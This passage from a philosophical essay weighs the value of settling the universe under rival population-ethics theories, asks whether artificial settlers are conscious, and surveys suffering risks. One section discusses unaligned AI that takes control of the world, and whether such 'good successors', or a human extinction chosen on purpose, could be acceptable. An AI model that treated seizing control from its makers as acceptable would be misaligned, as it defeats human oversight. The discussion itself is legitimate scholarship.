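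Budolfson and Spears (2022) report in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal arguments have proved it impossible to avoid the repugnant conclusion without rejecting some other principle. According to Arrhenius and Andersson's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), the problem arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters, not only for the total view. This weakens the repugnant conclusion as a reason to prefer a rival to the total view, though it doesn't make a universe of barely happy lives any more attractive.

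### Whether creating people benefits anyone

Another objection is that settlement does not benefit the settlers it brings into existence. Gottlieb quotes the philosopher John Broome's argument that living cannot be better for someone than never having lived. If it were, never living would have been worse for her, but there would have been no one for it to be worse for. If a better outcome must also be better for someone, then the settlers' 88.2 units of well-being do not make the flourishing future better than an empty universe.

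One can accept Broome's argument and still deny that a better outcome has to be better for someone. Gottlieb compares an outcome in which ten people suffer severe nausea with one containing ten different people, of whom only five suffer it. The second outcome seems better, although nobody exists in both. Likewise, the flourishing future seems better than a rapacious future full of misery, although the two have no settlers in common.

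Person-affecting theorists can reply that miserable lives make an outcome worse, even though happy lives don't make it better. This fits what many people think about having children. But any large population is likely to include a few people whose lives are not worth living, and if happy lives count for nothing, those few would make even the flourishing future worse than an empty universe.

Neutrality about happy lives also runs into difficulty if designers can give the same settlers a welfare of either 1 or 2. If creating them at either level leaves the universe exactly as good as before, the two options must be equally good. But the settlers would be better off at 2, which makes that option better. A defender of neutrality can avoid this contradiction by saying that existence and non-existence are not comparable in value, so that neither option is better than, worse than or exactly as good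 as creating no one. The view then gives little guidance on whether to settle at all.

Gottlieb thinks a moderate person-affecting view is more plausible than a strict one, though he notes that the philosopher Nick Beckstead rejects both. On the moderate view, creating a happy person has some value, but less than making an existing person happier. The argument from more lives would still hold under almost any discount that left new lives some value. If each new life counted for only a millionth as much as an existing one, the 10<sup>36</sup> possible lives in the Milky Way would still count for as much as 10<sup>30</sup> existing lives.

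### Lives just below the critical level

The critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion by counting lives with welfare between zero and *α* as a loss, but this leads to another bad result, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. If *α* is 0.6, filling the reachable universe with 100 units of people at a welfare of 0.5 has a value of −10, while creating 9 units of people at −0.5 has a value of −9.9. The view therefore ranks a universe full of people glad to be alive below one containing only people whose lives are not worth living.

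The average view can also favour adding people who suffer over adding people with good lives. Starting from the restrained future, with one unit at a welfare of 1, adding five units at 0.5 lowers the average to 0.58. Adding a fifth of a unit at −0.5 lowers it only to 0.75, so on this view adding the sufferers is better. *Population Ethics* gives a harsher case, in which only one person exists, in agony, and creating a million more people in very slightly less agony would improve the average.

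Greaves describes a dilemma about where to set the critical level, *α*. If *α* is low, a huge population just above it can outweigh any flourishing one, which is close to the repugnant conclusion. The higher it is, the more good lives count as bad additions. The choice of *α* also affects how the test futures rank. At a welfare of +0.5, the rapacious future is better than the restrained one if *α* is below 0.375 and worse if it is above. A critical level of 0.3 therefore gives the same ranking as the total view in this case.

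Critical-range views replace the single level with a band, say from 0 to 0.6. Adding a life with well-being inside the band makes an outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. One way to apply these views is to count one future as better than another only if it scores higher at every critical level in the band. The flourishing future is then better than the restrained one. The rapacious future at *w* = +0.5 scores higher than the restrained future at the bottom of the band and lower at the top, so it is neither better nor worse.

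This view avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, according to *Population Ethics*, but it can't support the common belief that a flourishing population is definitely better than a vast, barely happy one. It also gives no guidance where the total and critical-level views disagree most.

Anyone unsure which view is right could weight each by how likely it seems and choose the option with the highest expected value. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives grows, this method tends towards the option favoured by the total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks both are probably false, because their formulas multiply by *N* and the average view's does not. With enough lives at stake, a 1% belief in the total view can outweigh a 99% belief in the average view. The method needs a common unit for comparing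 value across the theories, and a critic may doubt that one exists. The choice can also remain hard when settlers' well-being falls between zero and *α*, because the total view counts adding such lives as good and the critical-level view counts it as bad.

### Beings beyond reach

The average view can behave like a critical-level view, even for someone certain that the average view is right. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove this in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* by counting the background population, which is everyone whose existence and welfare don't depend on what we choose. An average over everyone who ever lives has to include this population, from animals that died long ago to any aliens too far away for us to affect.

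Suppose the background population has *B* members with an average welfare of *α*. Adding *N* people with an average welfare of *Q* changes the overall average by

*N*(*Q* − *α*) / (*N* + *B*).

The numerator is the formula for the critical-level view, with the average welfare of the background population as the critical level. If *B* is much larger than *N* in every option, the denominator is almost the same for all of them, so the numerator determines the ranking.

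The next table gives the overall average for each test future, first with nobody else in the universe and then with a background population of 1,000 units.

| Future | No background | Background at 0 | Background at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 0.0811 | 0.6324 |
| Uniform | 2 | 0.1621 | 0.7135 |
| Rapacious (*w* = +0.5) | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.5995 |
| Restrained | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.6004 |

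With a background welfare of 0, the ranking is the same as on the total view. The flourishing future is now far ahead of the restrained one, and the rapacious future now ranks above the restrained one too. A background population of only 1.7 units would be enough to put the rapacious future ahead of the restrained one. With a background welfare of 0.6, the ranking is the same as on the critical-level view.

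Tarsney and Thomas call a view additive if the value of an outcome is the sum of what each life separately contributes. They prove similar results for several other non-additive views. Variable-value views, on which each extra life adds less as the population grows, also come to match a critical-level view. Many egalitarian views come to match prioritarianism, an additive view that gives more weight to benefits for the worse off.

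The average view was attractive partly because it avoided the repugnant conclusion, but it loses much of that advantage when there is a large background population. If that population's average welfare is 0, adding enough barely happy people is better than adding any given number of very happy ones. If it is well above 0, adding people with good lives can be worse than adding people with bad ones.

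How much this matters depends on the size of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming 10<sup>11</sup> were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. They estimate that at least 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> vertebrates have lived over the last 500 million years. Most of these animals probably had short lives with welfare close to zero, perhaps slightly below it.

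A choice about human survival illustrates how background population affects the average view. Ten billion people now have a welfare of 1 and face a 50% chance of catastrophe. If they avoid it, 10<sup>17</sup> people will later live at a welfare of 2. With no background population, the average view implies that giving up 2% of present welfare is worth it to cut the risk by one percentage point. With 10<sup>13</sup> background lives at welfare zero, a cut of about five in a million justifies the same sacrifice. With 10<sup>20</sup>, a cut of one in a billion is enough, almost exactly as on the critical-level view.

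On the average view, Earth's past animals affect the value of space settlement only in its early stages. Suppose future people have a welfare of 1 and past vertebrates had 0. If humanity stays on Earth and 10<sup>14</sup> more people live, the average over everyone, including the animals, is close to 0. If humanity settles the Solar System and 10<sup>27</sup> people live, the average is within a millionth of 1, and settling the rest of the reachable universe could hardly raise it further. The average view would therefore strongly favour leaving Earth but be almost indifferent between the restrained and flourishing futures.

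Only aliens could make up a background population large enough to change that. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach. If civilisations arise in many places, at least 99% of them should be beyond our reach, and their combined population could far exceed the number of people we might create. Their existence is speculative, and nobody knows how well their members' lives would go.

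The unknown welfare of distant civilisations, which we can never meet, could reverse the average view's verdict on settlement. If their average welfare is 0, adding settlers at a welfare of 1 is a great gain. If it is 2.5, even the very happy people of the uniform future lower the average, and the restrained future is the best of the four test futures because it adds the fewest people.

Defenders of the average view could avoid this by counting only people in the part of the future they can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that it is hard to see why improving one part of the universe should count in favour of an act that makes the whole worse. They also show that people who share this restricted view can work against each other. For example, suppose an early agent can create either one life with well-being 0, which will end before a later agent acts, or one life with well-being −1, which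 will begin after that agent acts. The later agent can then create either three lives with well-being 5 or one life with well-being 6.

If the early agent creates the life at 0, the later agent ignores it and creates the single life at 6. The early agent would prefer three lives at 5, because its average still includes the life at 0 and three lives at 5 would raise that average more. So the early agent creates the life at −1 instead, and the later agent then creates the three lives at 5 to reduce that life's effect on the average. Both agents would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three lives at 5 to this outcome. Settlers in distant galaxies could easily have such conflicts, since each colony can affect a different part of the future.

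Counting everyone also leaves people who hold the average view open to exploitation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that people in the Milky Way hold the average view and people in the Andromeda Galaxy hold the total view, and that the two groups can exchange messages but not travel. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of small animals with welfare close to zero and send proof that they had done so. Average welfare in the universe would fall almost to zero, and people in the Milky Way, still following the average view, would start acting as if they held the total view. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty reason to reject the average view, because nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

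## Whether the settlers' lives count

The settlers count towards total or average well-being only if their lives can go well or badly for them. Their abilities don't guarantee this, since a probe that can cross between galaxies and take a planet apart might experience nothing at all. A newborn baby can feel pain even though it can do almost nothing. A being has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake, and most philosophers think this depends on what the being can feel or want, not on how much it can do.

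Rational agency and conscious experience are easy to confuse because healthy human adults have both. A machine might track its own states and plan its own future without phenomenal consciousness, so there would be nothing it is like to be that machine. Philosophers who base moral standing on rational agency might still say that we owe it respect. But if nothing can be good or bad for such a machine, a billion more of them would add nothing to total well-being.

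### What a life needs to go well or badly

Theories of well-being fall into three main groups. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well if the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

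For a hedonist, an unconscious settler has zero welfare, however much it achieves. Desire theorists may disagree about its welfare, depending on what they think a desire is. If a desire is only a state that steers behaviour towards a goal, the settler has many desires and satisfies most of them. But a thermostat also steers a room towards a temperature, and few people think it benefits when the room gets there. If having a desire requires feeling drawn to something, the settler has none.

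On an objective list theory, the settler's life might contain achievement, since settling a galaxy is difficult, and perhaps knowledge. Friendship is less likely, because it seems to need affection. Many people who accept such a theory add that nothing on the list can benefit a being without experiences, as Gottlieb holds for welfare in general. If so, the unconscious settler's welfare is zero on this theory too.

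Suppose a rapacious agent is conscious and gets exactly what it wants, which is to reach the next galaxy before anyone else. On a simple desire theory, its life goes very well, even if it burnt a galaxy to get there. For a hedonist, it depends on how success feels. An agent that felt restless until each launch and only briefly relieved afterwards might keep moving faster than a contented one, and it could get everything it wanted while suffering on balance. On an objective list theory, its life might be mediocre, because it has technical knowledge and real achievements but no friends and no time for anything else.

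Nearly all the seeds at Hanson's stable frontier fail, so if each carried a mind that wanted to found a colony, very few of those minds would get what they wanted. A desire theorist therefore can't treat a successful settler's welfare as typical unless the seeds have no minds until they land.

Desire theories also need a way to compare the strength of desires in minds with very different designs. On the total view, the rapacious future, with 5 units of population, would need an average welfare above 17.6 to be better than the flourishing future. If welfare grows with the strength of the desires an agent satisfies, designers might reach that level by raising one number in a program. A hedonist would count this as a gain only if the agents felt better as a result.

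### Whether competition removes consciousness

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that even without a war or accident, competition could destroy what makes life worth living. He described two ways this might happen, both beginning with minds that run on computers and can copy themselves.

In one scenario, minds hand over more and more of their work to specialised modules. A mind can buy arithmetic from a module that does it more cheaply, and may be able to do the same with planning or memory. Eventually, the most efficient enterprises might consist of modules trading with one another, with no unified mind among them. If consciousness requires a unified mind, it would disappear even as the economy kept growing.

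In the other scenario, the minds stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Bostrom suggests that humour, art and play may have spread among humans partly because they display qualities that are hard to fake. Minds that could prove their abilities by letting others inspect them would not need such displays. Lineages that gave up the displays could put the resources this freed into growth, so the selection that favours speed at the frontier would also favour constant work.

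On the contrary view, consciousness might arise in any agent that can model the world, itself and its own thinking well enough. Rapacious settlers would need these abilities to build spacecraft, solve new problems and outwit rivals, so competition would preserve the abilities and consciousness with them. Their civilisation might also keep learning and changing its strategies, unlike the mindless spreading substance that people commonly imagine.

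Bostrom's argument assumes that designers or selection can remove consciousness without losing the abilities needed to win. The contrary view assumes that self-modelling brings experience in every efficient design, even one quite unlike a brain, and that the winners need to be intelligent. But a simple replicator might do better in empty territory, where there are no rivals to outwit, and even a civilisation with conscious planners might put most of its resources into machines that don't model themselves.

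Some evidence from humans suggests that an ability can exist without the experience that usually accompanies it. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can often point to objects they say they can't see. But they usually do it less well than sighted people, and they remain conscious in other ways, so blindsight doesn't show that an agent could function with no experience at all.

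Experiments on artificial agents could help show whether competition would remove self-modelling. It probably wouldn't if the most efficient agents kept developing models of themselves and performed worse without them. Such experiments couldn't show whether having a self-model feels like anything. That would take a theory of consciousness that has already been tested successfully on humans and animals. The agents' own reports are weak evidence, because a machine that has learnt from human writing can describe feelings it doesn't have.

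Even if all the settlers are conscious, they may not enjoy their lives. Pleasure may come with getting what one wants, but pain can motivate an agent just as well. If consciousness is robust, a rapacious future would not be empty, but *w* could still be positive or negative.

The simplest way to allow for doubt is to multiply a future's value by the probability that its settlers are conscious. Suppose the people in the restrained future are human, and the settlers in the other futures are machines. On the total view, the rapacious future at *w* = +0.5 then has a higher expected value than the restrained one if the probability is above 40%. The flourishing future does if the probability is above about 1.1%. But settlers who share a design are probably all conscious or all unconscious, so choosing the flourishing future at 1.1% means accepting a 98.9% chance that no one conscious lives in 98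 of the 100 regions. Someone who accepts the arithmetic might still refuse that gamble.

The discount could also be too large. If consciousness comes in degrees, artificial minds might be more conscious than human ones. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists how degrees of consciousness affect the value of experiences as an open question.

### Running the same mind twice

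The uniform future's total of 176.4 comes from copies of one very happy kind of life. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. Duplication is his name for the claim that there are two, and Unification is his name for the claim that there is one. Whether there are two persons is a separate question.

Unification reduces the uniform future's total only where the copies' experiences are exactly alike. Two settlers with the same design who look at different stars have different experiences, and both count. But if computers run one mind in one virtual world from the same starting point, every run produces the same experiences, and Unification counts them once. The table shows how the total depends on the share of distinct experiences, assuming all are equally happy.

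| Share of experiences that are distinct | Total with Duplication | Total with Unification |
|---|---|---|
| All | 176.4 | 176.4 |
| Half | 176.4 | 88.2 |
| One in 100 | 176.4 | 1.8 |
| A single life, run everywhere | 176.4 | Almost 0 |

If nobody in the flourishing future repeats anyone else's experience, Unification ranks the uniform future below the flourishing one when fewer than half of the uniform future's experiences are distinct. It ranks the uniform future below the restrained one when fewer than about one in 176 are distinct. Unification makes no difference on the average view, because a single life at a welfare of 2 has the same average as any number of copies.

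Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less bad if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did, so under Unification nobody could create or prevent any experience. Even the flourishing future would then add nothing if its settlers had human-like minds.

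He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. In a large enough universe, some observers will correctly measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 kelvin, and a few will mistakenly get 3.1. Our own reading of 2.7 is evidence because correct readings outnumber mistaken ones. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience occurs exactly once, and the correct readings no longer outnumber the mistaken ones. Unification would also make a person's consciousness depend on distant strangers. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state new to the universe, and stop at 10:34.

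The appeal to an infinite universe is the weakest part of this case. Bruno (2008), replying on a mailing list, called the argument wishful thinking. He held that ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some experiences are rarer than others. Someone who accepts Duplication also needs a way to compare infinite worlds, since adding a galaxy of happy people to an infinite number of them doesn't obviously increase the total.

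Bostrom found only one defender of Unification in the literature, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. A surgeon swaps small matching parts between them until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, there was no moment at which you moved, yet you seem to end up on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity. At every moment there are two working brains, so there can be two streams of experience whichever brain is you.

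When a machine's parts are duplicated, it is unclear how many minds it contains. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire of a conscious computer in two along its length. In his view, putting a perfect insulator between the halves creates a second computer and a second stream of experience, because each half could then respond to different inputs without affecting the other. Moving the halves apart afterwards creates no further experience. He argues that if the insulation is imperfect or the components are unreliable, the number of identical experiences can be a fraction.

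This affects how to count settlers that use spare hardware to guard against errors. If a settler runs on three processors and compares their results after every basic operation, then on Bostrom's account there is probably one stream of experience, because no single operation is complex enough to produce experience on its own. If the processors ran independently for an hour between comparisons, there could be three streams. A civilisation could then triple its total happiness by checking its computers less often, which even a supporter of Duplication may find hard to accept.

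Speed raises a similar problem. The Global Priorities Institute asks whether a pleasure's duration should be measured in clock time or felt time. If clock time counts, settlers could increase the value of a pleasant thought by running it a million times more slowly. If felt time counts, a settler that thinks a million times faster than a human has a million times as much life in a year, so the number of settlers is a poor guide to the amount of well-being.

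### Whether humans should give way

If artificial lives can count fully, they might also go better than human ones. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) concludes from this that humans should arrange their own extinction. Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness and love, and that leaving out human failings such as cruelty will be comparatively easy.

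He argues from what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should make later generations much better off whenever this requires relatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures could turn them into well-being more efficiently than humans do. He concludes that we should leave the resources to them once their lives would be significantly better than ours.

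Shiller supports the principle by comparing it with a more familiar one, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. People who accept this think it wrong to warm the climate for profit, even if the victims wouldn't otherwise have been born. Since different choices produce different people, the duty must be to avoid the worse of two futures, rather than to avoid making particular individuals worse off. Shiller sees no good reason why it shouldn't apply equally to choosing the better future. He adds that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the far future, so a duty that counted only harms would forbid nearly all of them.

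Shiller doesn't defend killing anyone or forcing anyone to accept replacement by artificial descendants. Each human generation could instead be smaller than the last, and the final one would have those descendants for company. He calls replacement the good and decent thing to do, but he accepts that people may have a right to natural children and leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

One objection is that struggle and imperfection give human lives depth. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever imperfections make a life better, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. Another objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. He thinks starting from scratch would be easier, and adds that human bodies would still need a lot of land and food. A third is that humans are valuable because they add to the world's variety. He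 answers that artificial minds could vary more, and that a small human community could remain.

Shiller's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the makers choose their successors' characters, but successors who spread rapidly through space may not keep those characters for long. He grants that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that we had made conscious minds, but says this doubt doesn't affect the moral question. It still matters a great deal to the decision whether to create such successors, because nobody would be in a position to correct a mistake.

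Scarcity also gives little reason for human extinction once settlers can leave Earth. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) ask whether we should replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant respect, if we could do so only by ending every human life. They call this the Difficult Question and see reasons for both answers. Belonging to a particular species doesn't seem to give anyone special value, but it seems unfair to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love.

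Their compromise is to preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and rearrange the rest of the accessible universe to produce as much moral value as possible. They report that Bostrom made a similar proposal in 2014, to keep the Milky Way for humans and turn almost everything else into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. The result would be much like the uniform future with the restrained future at its centre. In the model, replacing one region of the uniform future with the restrained one would lower the total from 176.4 to 175.6.

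Baum and Owe think the case for the compromise is strong but not definitive. Someone who wants the greatest possible value will object to even a small loss. Someone who values natural processes even on lifeless planets will object to rearranging the rest. Baum and Owe doubt the second view because they think Earth is plainly more valuable than a dead planet. The compromise also works only if the successors respect the boundary, which rapacious agents would have no reason to do.

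A more modest case for artificial successors doesn't require humans to leave. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could add meaning to human lives, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. But this gives us a reason to create successors that resemble us in ways we care about, not just any successors that can spread.

### Successors with aims of their own

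Shiller's successors have the characters their makers chose, but in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered systems that aren't trying to do what their makers want. He noted that a universe full of successful AI systems could be good because they brought about what humans wanted, or because it was good in itself for the systems to get what *they* wanted. He guessed that the second would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, though he thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

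Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction counts as zero and aligned AI would produce the flourishing future, the successor's future must be worth more than 79.4 on the total view to pass this test. The rapacious future at *w* = +0.5 is worth 2.5, far below that. The uniform future passes easily, but this will persuade only people who accept the total view and count every copy.

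However, human extinction may not have a value of zero. An AI that had no moral value and took all the galaxies within reach would be much worse than human extinction if valuable alien life could otherwise have settled them.

In one example, Christiano imagines simulating Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then giving its members control of the real world. Nobody would have designed them to serve human aims, but they might still love one another and care about strangers. He also found the golden rule a compelling reason to be generous. If many civilisations faced the same danger from AI, they might all do better by handing control to others who would have done the same for them.

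This would be hard to do in practice. The simulators would have to predict whether the simulated people would be equally generous, and they couldn't fully simulate a civilisation that used more computing power than they had. They could rerun history under many conditions and watch what people did, but behaviour before a civilisation has powerful AI may be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

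Critics also suspected that the idea of a good unaligned successor was circular. If we approve of the simulated people because they value love and curiosity, their aims already match ours, whether or not anyone intended it. Christiano avoids a contradiction by defining an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its makers want, which a good successor need not do. But the criticism still suggests that good successors would be rare among minds with random aims. Christiano strongly preferred aligned AI even to an AI that would probably be a good successor, because people who kept control could think for longer and hand it over later.

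Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about such minds in his essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He thinks many people dismiss them because they picture a machine that wants only paperclips. He finds no clear reason to expect unaligned systems to be less conscious, or to create less consciousness, than aligned ones. He tentatively concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain from a total utilitarian standpoint, and could be neutral. He thinks its value is much clearer on views that give special weight to the human species or to people alive now.

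Much of this disagreement is about where most future minds would come from. If they are workers who build and run everything else, their satisfaction could make up most of the value, even if their projects are worthless. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* rejected Barnett's argument from preferences because he expected most beings to exist for reasons other than economic production. Christiano similarly doubted that an AI pursuing other goals would create enough good experiences as a by-product, since nobody would be trying to produce them.

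## The weight of suffering

Suffering can be a by-product too. Settlers who care only about reaching the next galaxy might build machines that feel pain, and so might settlers who care a great deal about happiness. How far this counts against settlement depends on three separate claims. The first is a prediction that large-scale settlement would contain a great deal of suffering. The second is that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. The third, and most demanding, is that no amount of happiness can offset suffering beyond some extreme threshold.

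In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) gives a probability of about 70% that colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. He counts only suffering and accepts that happiness would plausibly increase as well, so someone can accept his estimate and still welcome settlement.

In the rapacious future at *w* = −0.5, total welfare is −2.5, or −250 if suffering counts a hundredfold. An empty universe would be better in both cases, so the extra weight changes only the size of the loss. In a mostly happy future, it can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose 1% of people in the flourishing future live at −1 and everyone else lives at 1. The total is 86.4 unweighted, but about −0.9 with the hundredfold weight. The restrained future with the same 1% has a weighted total of −0.01, so staying close to home becomes the less bad option.

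Mogensen (2022) defines a threshold view in *The weight of suffering*, on which adding a single life of sufficiently terrible suffering makes a population worse, however many good lives are added with it. A life with a welfare of −0.5 may not be bad enough to fall below the threshold. But if even one person in the flourishing future did fall below it, an empty universe would be better on this view.

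Mogensen shows that this view follows from two premises many people find plausible, given a few structural assumptions such as transitivity. The first is that some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives only just not worth living. The second is that enough of these barely bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. The first premise implies that a single life of agony is worse than any number of barely bad lives. If it were no worse than 1,000 of them, for example, ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten trillion barely bad ones, which contradicts the premise. Since enough barely bad lives outweigh any number of good ones, one life of agony does too.

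Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and a reader can avoid it by denying either premise. One premise is false on the total view, which implies that enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. The other is false if some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones. That would matter for settlement if the barely bad lives belonged to vast numbers of insects or simple programs.

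Defenders of a threshold often appeal to how terrible the worst suffering is. Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, holds that imposing extreme suffering for the sake of extreme pleasure is far worse than imposing milder suffering for the sake of milder pleasure. Others appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. According to Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization*, anyone who thinks Omelas shouldn't exist ought to reconsider supporting space settlement, because almost any future we can expect would be worse than Omelas.

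Mogensen thinks readers of the story mainly object to using the child as a means to other people's happiness. His own reaction changes when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and her pain does nothing for the city. But some of the suffering that settlers might cause would resemble the child's, because the minds that suffer would be doing the work that keeps everyone else happy.

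### Sources of suffering

A probe has to detect damage and correct its course, and the programs that do this might learn from something like reward and punishment. Tomasik worries that advanced AI would run learning programs on a massive scale, and that some might be similar enough to the pain processes in our brains to suffer. Rapacious and benevolent settlers would both need error signals, but only benevolent ones would have a reason to spend resources on making them painless.

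It may be possible to design minds that feel no pain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give reasons why evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. An injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring far more than any one meal can increase it. Animals also escape from pain quickly, so a brief pain has to be intense for them to learn as much from it as from a longer pleasure. Designed minds wouldn't have to follow this pattern, unless suffering made them better at their work.

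The settlers might also use whole minds as workers. Tomasik argues that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need intelligent, possibly sentient robots to run its mines and factories. Benevolent settlers would need workers too, perhaps far more workers than citizens. If each person in the flourishing future relied on ten small workers with a welfare of −0.1 each, total welfare would fall from 88.2 to 0, even if the workers used hardly any resources.

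Detailed simulations might be more common among benevolent settlers than rapacious ones. Tomasik imagines scientists simulating evolution on many kinds of planet, including all the animals that die in pain soon after birth. Settlers racing at Hanson's frontier would have little time for such research, though any agent that expected a fight might simulate battles to plan for it. Tomasik adds that minds simulated by our descendants would be more likely to suffer than those simulated by a random alien civilisation, because our descendants would tend to simulate minds like their own.

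Wildlife would spread mainly through well-meaning settlers, who might seed planets with life because they think a living planet is better than a dead one. Many animals have far more young than can survive (a cod may produce a million fry), so most of the resulting lives might be short and end painfully. Tomasik suspects that making planets habitable will hardly matter, because it takes thousands of years and digital minds won't need it. He worries more about small capsules that could start life on distant planets, since these would be easier to send.

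Benevolent settlers might also rescue animals already suffering on other planets. Tomasik doubts that this would reduce suffering overall. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and settlers could use the rest to run vastly more computation. Unless very little of that computation involved suffering, they would probably cause more suffering than they relieved.

Rapacious agents might cause less suffering than benevolent ones, because they leave fewer resources for minds of any kind. At *w* = −0.5, the rapacious future contains 2.5 units of suffering. The flourishing future would contain more if over 2.8% of its population lived at −1. Someone who counted only suffering would then have to prefer the rapacious future.

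Conflict could cause suffering among both kinds of settler. An indifferent agent might threaten to torture simulated people unless a rival gave up territory, and the threat would work only if the rival cared about those people. In his Sentience Institute essay *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) counts such threats as a reason to expect a bad future. He notes that agents might prevent threats by committing in advance to ignore them, and that a threat may work without anyone carrying it out.

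### Whether settlement leads to war

In 2018, Torres, who writes about existential risk, argued that settlement would probably lead to catastrophic conflict. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) contains Torres's own summary of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Settlers will diverge into many species and cultures.
2. Beings so different won't trust one another, so they will arm themselves.
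3. A common government could keep the peace, but space is too large for one.
4. The threat of retaliation won't keep the peace either.
5. Settlement will therefore lead to war and great suffering, and we should delay it.

Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that settlers would diverge. But he expects people who stay on Earth to diverge too, once they can redesign their bodies and minds, and they could attack one another much more easily than distant settlers could. He argues that if diversity leads to war, Torres's reasoning would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth. He finds this repugnant and blames attempts to impose uniformity for the worst atrocities in history. His argument is a good reason not to treat diversity as a problem unique to space, but it doesn't show that a diverse universe would be peaceful.

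Torres's argument about mistrust relies on the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. Weapons bought for defence can look like preparation for an attack, so neighbours may arm against each other even if all of them want peace. Ćirković replies that aggression comes from natural selection, which digital minds would leave behind. That doesn't answer the security dilemma, which can arise from fear alone. It also fits badly with his claim that a machine that wanted spaceships would defeat one that wanted paperclips and fill the universe with its own values, since that would also be a kind of selection.

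Torres doubts that any government could act in time across such distances. A message takes about 20 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, and the Andromeda Galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Ćirković objects that this treats very different kinds of settlement alike. Delays last minutes or hours within the Solar System and years or decades between nearby stars, and he compares the latter to delays in ancient empires. He concedes that delays of thousands or millions of years could have at least some of the effects Torres describes, and settling the reachable universe would involve delays that long.

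Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can identify it and still strike back. Torres thinks that billions of species would make identification very hard, and that defences often lag behind new weapons, so a frightened civilisation might attack first. Ćirković answers that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage and could destroy anything worth stealing, while billions of stars would have no defenders. He also calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release. But an attacker acting out of fear wouldn't be looking for plunder, and it could kill a planet's inhabitants with far less energy.

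In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), Danaher thinks isolation would make conflict less likely, because colonies that share no resources have little to fight over. He thinks Torres's argument shows at most that we can't rule out a catastrophic war. Torres then argues for delay using the maximin rule, which tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Danaher objects that giving remote possibilities so much weight would also require extreme caution in many everyday activities.

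A catastrophic war might cause relatively little suffering if it killed everyone instantly. On the total view, it would still be a disaster because it would destroy so many good lives. Someone who cared only about suffering would worry more about long wars, or about the constant fear that Torres expects between them. Torres also mentions simulations full of agony, and Ćirković objects that the argument ignores the happiness other simulations could contain. He thinks this happiness would compensate for the agony even on the most suffering-averse theories, but a threshold view rules that out.

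Torres assumes that no other species could settle the universe. Ćirković argues that if one could, staying at home would leave the resources to aliens and make Earth an easy target. Tomasik tests this kind of argument with invented numbers. Suppose settlement guided by human values has a value of −0.5 and alien settlement −1. If there is a 50% chance that human values will stop guiding settlement from Earth and it will turn out as badly as alien settlement, its expected value is −0.75. Settling would then be better than staying at home only if the probability of aliens settling in our place were above 75%, and Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident.

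### Whether happiness would outweigh suffering

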